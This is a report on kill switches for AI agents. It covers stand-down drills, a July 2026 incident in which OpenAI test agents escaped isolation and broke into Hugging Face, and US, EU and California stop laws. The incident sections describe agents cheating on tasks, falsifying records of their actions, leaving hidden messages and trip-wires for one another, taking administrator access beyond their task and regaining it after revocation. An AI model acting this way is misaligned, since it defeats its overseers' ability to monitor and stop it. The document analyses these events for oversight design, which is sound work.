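Companies also need to be able to shut down agents outside office hours. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security vendor, compares an agent to a user who works nights and weekends, and says "someone has to be able to stop it immediately, without a meeting". Companies must therefore choose that person in advance and accept that he or she will sometimes stop an agent that was working properly.

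A company could also let software shut down an agent. In separate advice on cyber defence, reported in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC recommends automating the lowest-risk actions first, which often involve advising a person rather than changing a system. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warns that defenders can't automate as freely as attackers because they risk breaking the systems they are protecting. He also wants more research on how to prove that an action is low-risk.

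For the invoice agent, an alarm could automatically hold unsent payments, since releasing them later does little harm. A person could then decide whether to disable the authorization server, a step that might stop every other agent in the finance department. But automatic holds don't remove the need for prevention. NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse said in response to the summer's incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough.

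### Stand-down drills

A security team can disable every component on its list and still have agents running. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a test called a stand-down drill. The security team orders the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. Both checks are necessary because an agent without access may still be running up a bill with the model provider, and an idle agent may still hold a valid token. The article argues that organisations should test agents as a group and give them no access until they pass.

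The article reports no results from such drills, and a careless one could give false confidence. If an agent stops because its model received an instruction and followed it, the company has learned little about its kill switch. The security team should run the drill without telling the model, while the agents are busy and have more jobs queued.

The evidence should come from records the agents can't change, such as the bank's list of payments and the model provider's count of requests. In the OpenAI incident, some agents falsified records of their own actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems) and a researcher from Redwood Research, found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the falsifications METR saw were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out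 subtler ones.

A drill also has to last long enough. If tokens expire after an hour and the scheduler runs at 2 a.m., a check ten minutes after the stop would come too early to test either, so the team would have to keep watching until the next morning. METR describes agents that set up automatic "trip-wires", which sent information to other agents after the first agent had finished. A list of running agents would not have revealed these trip-wires.

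### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. It had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents given these unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and later searched Hugging Face for material about the test.

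These were research agents with reduced safeguards, not a customer deployment. METR found that about 95% ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI says its preliminary experiments show that the instructions and harness it uses for its products can make attacks on infrastructure in this test more than 100 times rarer. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often office agents will break out, but it provides an unusually detailed record of how two companies responded.

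The timeline combines the accounts of OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Clock times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the software store, and take it offline |
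| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
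| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 points to unusual activity inside OpenAI; at 17:37 staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations, and OpenAI blocks ExploitGym completely |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
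| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the same family |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at a security conference and dates the first contact between the companies to 16 July rather than 17 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two members of Congress introduced a kill-switch bill two days later.

### How Hugging Face stopped an unknown attacker

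Hugging Face found the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several of them. Staff then closed the weakness the agents had used, revoked stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They were able to do this without knowing who the attacker was because a company can cancel its own keys no matter who holds them.

The machines had to be rebuilt because the agents had left a program on them that checked for new instructions every five seconds. That program would have remained even if OpenAI had shut down every agent that weekend, so the incident had to be stopped both at OpenAI and on the affected machines.

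The response took about two days from the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's systems. The agents had taken less than 13 hours to get from one program to administrator access across several groups of machines. Damage to customers was still limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently connected with the tests.

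Much of the break-in happened over a weekend, and all three OpenAI alerts in the timeline came on a Saturday or Sunday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that they said would usually take days. A security team that plans to use an outside model in an emergency should check beforehand whether the provider will allow that use.

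Something other than Hugging Face's response may have helped end the intrusion. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment around the start of 12 July, including those of every main coordinator it had identified. It doesn't know why. Activity directed at Hugging Face then fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face cut off access.

### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and agents at OpenAI kept working. On 19 July some of them broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure. Agents running on a different unreleased model found digital keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. They could issue themselves new credentials, so revoking their current ones would not have kept them out for long.

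OpenAI's staff discovered the connection with Hugging Face almost by accident. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

Clearly labelling agent traffic, as the NCSC later recommended, might have saved a week. If Hugging Face had recognised the traffic as OpenAI's on 13 July, it could have phoned OpenAI, which might have stopped the runs before they reached deeper into its own systems. But the agents sent much of their traffic through other companies' services, which would probably have removed any label.

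### The stops that OpenAI delayed

OpenAI had earlier opportunities to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

On 27 June the responders had already linked the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and seen the message board. No customers depended on the run, and pausing it would only have lost some computing time and delayed the results, so even a modest suspicion could have justified a pause. In fairness to the on-call staff, if an invoice agent starts probing the company's network, something is clearly wrong, but this was a hacking test, and similar behaviour by an agent told to hack something can look like ordinary work.

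On 5 July, OpenAI concentrated on repairing the software store. It revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had used, then resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. The repairs closed one route for leaving messages, but OpenAI had not changed the agents trained while the old board existed, and they soon found another.

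On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. Staff probably spent part of that time working out what to stop, because the alert concerned unusual account activity and they connected it to ExploitGym only later.

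AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident on 28 July and responded faster. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test and contained the agents within about an hour of discovering what they were doing. But AISI's problem was much smaller, involving a single task run 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, so the one-hour response did not prevent harm.

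OpenAI has since given its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes from receiving a severe alert to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June this rule would probably have required a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July it would have called for a pause about two hours before the agents read the stored keys, if staff had already worked out which runs to pause.

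The deadline changes the default when people are unsure. Previously, the run continued until someone made a case for stopping it. OpenAI is also working on a system that will end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, much as Toyota's line stops when the team leader is busy. OpenAI can do this because interrupting a test does little harm. A hospital or bank that applied the same rule to agents serving customers would need to weigh the 30-minute limit against the harm an interruption would cause.

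### What showed only across many runs

Someone examining one agent could have learned that it was breaking the rules, but not how many others were involved. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

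These 1,200 were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. If there were 20,000, participants made up 6%, and a reviewer who read ten runs at random would have had a 54% chance of finding none of them:

0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

With more agents, reviewers would have been more likely to miss them all. A reviewer who found one might still have stopped only that run.

One such run could still have been enough to raise the alarm. METR found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI reached that conclusion already knowing what to look for, so the claim should be tested on a new kind of misconduct.

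Assembling the wider picture takes a lot of work. METR spent about $400,000 on computing over six days to study some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. It had to give much of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while. A program that only counts messages between supposedly isolated agents would be far cheaper and could have raised an alarm, though it would not have shown what the agents were planning. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages.

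The group also had no single agent whose removal would clearly have stopped it. The most prominent coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and others became more active around the time of the attack. OpenAI took the message board offline, but a new one appeared three days later. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The surest way to stop the group was to end every run, but that required a complete list of the models and tests involved, and OpenAI was still finding more to add nine days later.

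## Laws and government orders that assign the power to stop

OpenAI and Hugging Face each decided when to stop the agents in July 2026, because no AI law specified when they had to. A law can require a company to build a working way to stop its agents, make someone responsible for using it, or let an official order a stop. The EU has done some of all three. The US government has ordered a stop without a law written for that purpose.

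### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that employers use to choose staff. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must design it so that the people overseeing it can disregard its outputs and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (quoted in Perez). Under Article 26, the deployer (the company that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

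Suppose an employer buys an agent that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The provider has to build in a way to stop the agent, and the employer has to choose a recruiter who can use it. If the recruiter notices that the agent puts nearly everyone over 50 at the bottom, the employer probably has "reason to consider" that the agent threatens people's rights. The employer must then suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities.

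The EU AI Act leaves many details of suspending an agent to the employer. Article 26 places the duty to suspend on the company, so a recruiter may still need the personnel director's permission. The company must act when it has "reason to consider" that the agent may present a risk, which could mean one strange ranking or a statistical analysis of a thousand. Perez also points out that the Act sets no conditions for resuming operation. The employer could suspend the agent and switch it back on the next day, whereas everyone on an American offshore platform knows who decides when halted work may restart.

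Many agents are not covered by Article 14's requirement for a stop button. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does and whose rights it affects. The paper classifies a recruitment agent as high-risk, but an agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. The manufacturer's invoice agent would therefore not need a stop button, even if it could lose a lot of money.

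Nannini and colleagues also note that the agent's provider and the model's provider may be different companies with different duties. Article 14 concerns the agent. Under Article 93, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", ask the provider of the underlying general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model would halt every agent that depends on it, including those that work properly.

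The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident. The state can separately require a suspension or withdrawal. In the EU, by contrast, the immediate duty to suspend falls on the deployer, who is more likely to see the harm first. A developer can correct the fault for all its customers at once, but only after one of them has reported it. An older South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of information services,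 which Perez says operates only when an agency requests it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how a government stop can work when no statute sets out the procedure. Anthropic had released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5, available to the public from 9 June, had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

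On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who work for Anthropic. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Perez says hundreds of millions of people used the service, and 90 minutes was far too little time to build a way to sort them by nationality, so Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

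The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It disclosed no specific national-security finding, and it did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. It may have had good reasons for some of this secrecy, since details of the bypass would have helped anyone trying to use it. But the secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the danger justified the stop.

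Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A stop averts little harm if an attacker can switch to a competitor's model. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing the model from everyone costs $100 million and prevents an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. The stop is worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds 10%. But if the attacker could succeed with another model four times out of five, the stop would prevent only $200 million of damage on average, and the threshold would rise to 50%. The government could still have been right to order the stop, but it would have needed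 much stronger evidence that an attack was likely.

If blocking only the bypass cost $5 million and worked just as well, the threshold for a stop would fall from 10% to 0.5%. Anthropic eventually did something like this by training a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The government had tried to separate users by nationality, whereas the classifier separated requests by purpose, which Anthropic's systems could actually observe. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

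That same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, though the arrangement was voluntary. Delaying a release also has drawbacks, but no customer yet depends on the model to run a payment system or a help desk.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the US government a statutory power to order such stops. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

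The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. A manufacturer whose invoice agent depends on the model could then keep working on an earlier version, though more slowly, instead of having to stop.

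The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But the Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of the following:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
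- The system concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

Only the second of these requires actual damage, so DHS could sometimes act early. The last two are broad enough to include minor faults. A coding agent that hides one failed test from a monitoring program has arguably concealed an action. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which is the main protection against shutting down a widely used model over such a minor fault.

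The bill would probably not have authorised the June directive. A person who bypasses a safeguard is misusing the model, and nobody had shown that Fable 5 had resisted a shutdown, concealed anything or caused deaths or large losses. But the bill would have required Anthropic to be able to suspend a pattern of use, which might have given both sides a better option than withdrawing the models.

The bill might also miss the July break-in at Hugging Face, which helped prompt it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and that the break-in began in a test with an unreleased model. DHS could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents left it, and that some of the agents ran on a public model. Lawyers would be arguing about this while the agents were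 still running, so it would be better to settle the wording beforehand.

The company, rather than DHS, would carry out the order on its own servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. It would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would then check. Refusing could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with the minimum qualifying revenue of $500 million would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days.

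Speed is a weakness of the proposed law, which would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident. Hugging Face cut off its intruders in about two days. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He thinks officials are more likely to misuse it. He also fears that companies would do just enough to meet the government's standard instead of competing to be safer.

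Thierer's first objection applies more to the emergency orders than to the duty to build a stop. A company that must be able to suspend one pattern of use can do so on its own initiative, without waiting for DHS to consult two other officials. His fear of a minimum standard is harder to assess because it depends on how demanding the rules are and how much companies would do without them.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants companies, not any government, to control the kill switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). The bill would partly satisfy him, since the company would keep the stop capacity but DHS would gain stop authority. In the same report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorses kill switches under human control, while its co-founder, Bill Gates, calls them "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring.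 The two ideas are complementary, because a company can use monitoring to detect a problem but still needs a working stop to end it.

### California's order and proposal

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order did not itself require a kill switch. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

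The resulting report recommends giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu's coverage, describes the conditions, which the table compares with the federal bill.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| What would justify an order | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control |
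| How strong the measure could be | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive that removes the threat |
| How the company could object | Petition DHS within 48 hours, without suspending the order, or a federal court within 60 days | Ask a court for a temporary injunction; the order takes effect in the meantime |
| When the order would end | Not specified | Once the imminent danger has passed |
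| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days | 48 hours, down from 15 days under current state rules |

The 48-hour figure comes from CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's version would let officials act before an incident, which is appropriate when the danger could be catastrophic. But they would have to judge what an AI system is about to do, usually from evidence that the company holds. The recommendations therefore call for licensed independent auditors who would have access to the models and send regulators their unredacted findings. These auditors may still know little about the hospitals or banks that would lose access to a model if it were shut down.

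Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. A demonstration can reveal faults when they are much easier to repair than they would be during an emergency. The federal bill requires the same kind of ability but provides for an audit only after DHS has issued an order and the company has confirmed that it complied.

CalMatters reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain their systems, while Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, says it would also cover developers that cannot contain them. A fine may persuade a developer that refuses, but ordering a developer to contain a system it can't control won't stop that system. If agents have copied themselves to another company's computers, officials would need to order that company to act. Perez proposes an emergency power over infrastructure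 for this reason, though shutting down a data centre may also interrupt service for unrelated customers.

Neither proposal was law in late November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* quotes Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican, supporting a kill switch and hoping for some AI legislation before the new Congress takes office on 3 January. In California, Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents state action as a response to federal inaction. Congress could limit what California does, however. Broadband Breakfast reports that another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states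 from adding certain duties for AI developers, including duties on audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

### Where the missing power lies

Perez's study of reported incidents suggests that these proposals would leave out many of the harms people already report. No stop occurred in about 80% of those incidents. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring where a stop had been possible, usually nobody had clear authority to intervene. The federal bill and California's recommendations would give authority mainly for catastrophes and loss of control, and a local government's use of a biased scoring program would rarely come near either threshold.

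Vehicles and robots mostly lacked a means of being stopped, so a duty to build and test one could matter more than giving another official the power to order a stop. Stops were also more common among the more autonomous systems, which Perez treats as an early sign of the problem with agents. Stops may be more common there because people notice a runaway machine sooner than a biased score.

Perez fixed the coding rules in advance, which kept him from adjusting them to suit the results, but the two language models that applied them could still both make the same mistake. The models also had to judge whether someone could have stopped a system, which is often hard even for an investigator with access to the people and logs involved. The split between missing authority and missing means depends on that judgment, so it is less certain than the count of stops. The incidents also range from deepfakes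 to robots, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of how often people fail to stop an AI agent.

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws and standards, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve and when operation may resume. He found that no leading developer's safety framework provided for halting a model that was already running.

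Governments have more power to stop AI agents than a count of AI laws suggests. California's motor vehicle department could order Waymo off the freeways because it already regulated the cars, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. These powers come from laws with other purposes, so they may be poorly suited to the danger. An export rule, for example, can bar foreigners from a model but has no obvious use against an agent that is paying invoices twice.

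In Perez's view, courts and agencies do best after a harm has become visible and affects many people. They do worse with catastrophes that happen too fast for anyone to assemble a case, and with small harms that need stopping before they add up. For example, if an invoice agent overpaid hundreds of suppliers by a few dollars each, no public authority would be likely to hear of it before the company did.

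### Who takes the blame

A law that gives a person the power to stop an AI agent also gives investigators someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the person nearest an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators made matters worse by following their training.

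AI agents can put people in the same position. Anthropic's testers refused only about 14% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If a company makes a clerk approve hundreds of actions a day and one turns out badly, its records will include the clerk's approval but probably not the fact that most people in the clerk's place would have approved it too. Passi and Singh's warning about responsibility without time, training or authority applies here, as does Juran's account of the chief inspector who had to explain defects someone else had made.

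Making nobody in particular responsible also has drawbacks, because everyone can assume that someone else will act, as riders may have done at Davis station. A named overseer has a reason to learn the system, and suppliers and customers know whom to call. If overseers could never face consequences, a recruiter who saw the agent rejecting older applicants and did nothing would be treated the same as one who never had access to the rankings.

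People on both sides could accept that responsibility should depend on control. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so it would be unfair to blame anyone watching for failing to stop it. The people who chose the agent's permissions and the hosting company's deletion rules bear more responsibility. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting email and told it to stop, but it did not, so the missing control matters more than her reaction. An overseer who had a clear warning, enough time and a working stop, and still did nothing, has a much weaker defence.

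The AI Act requires employers to give overseers training, authority and support. These are not enough when the agent works too fast for anyone to follow. A court would then have to ask whether the provider designed a system that people could oversee, as Article 14 requires, before asking whether the recruiter overseeing it was paying attention.

The AI Kill Switch Act penalizes companies and does not name an individual overseer. A company can be fined for breaking the Act's own rules, such as by failing to maintain a way to stop its AI or failing to obey an order, although FOX 13 Seattle describes the Act as making developers legally responsible for the harm their software causes. A company could comply fully and still face an ordinary lawsuit over that harm.

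People also need protection when they stop something by mistake. Workers on offshore platforms can halt dangerous work without fear of reprisal, but the AI Kill Switch Act does not similarly protect an employee who shuts down an agent that turns out to be working properly. The employee might therefore wait too long for fear of losing their job. The Act also provides no compensation for customers if DHS orders a mistaken stop, so officials would bear few of the consequences of acting too soon.
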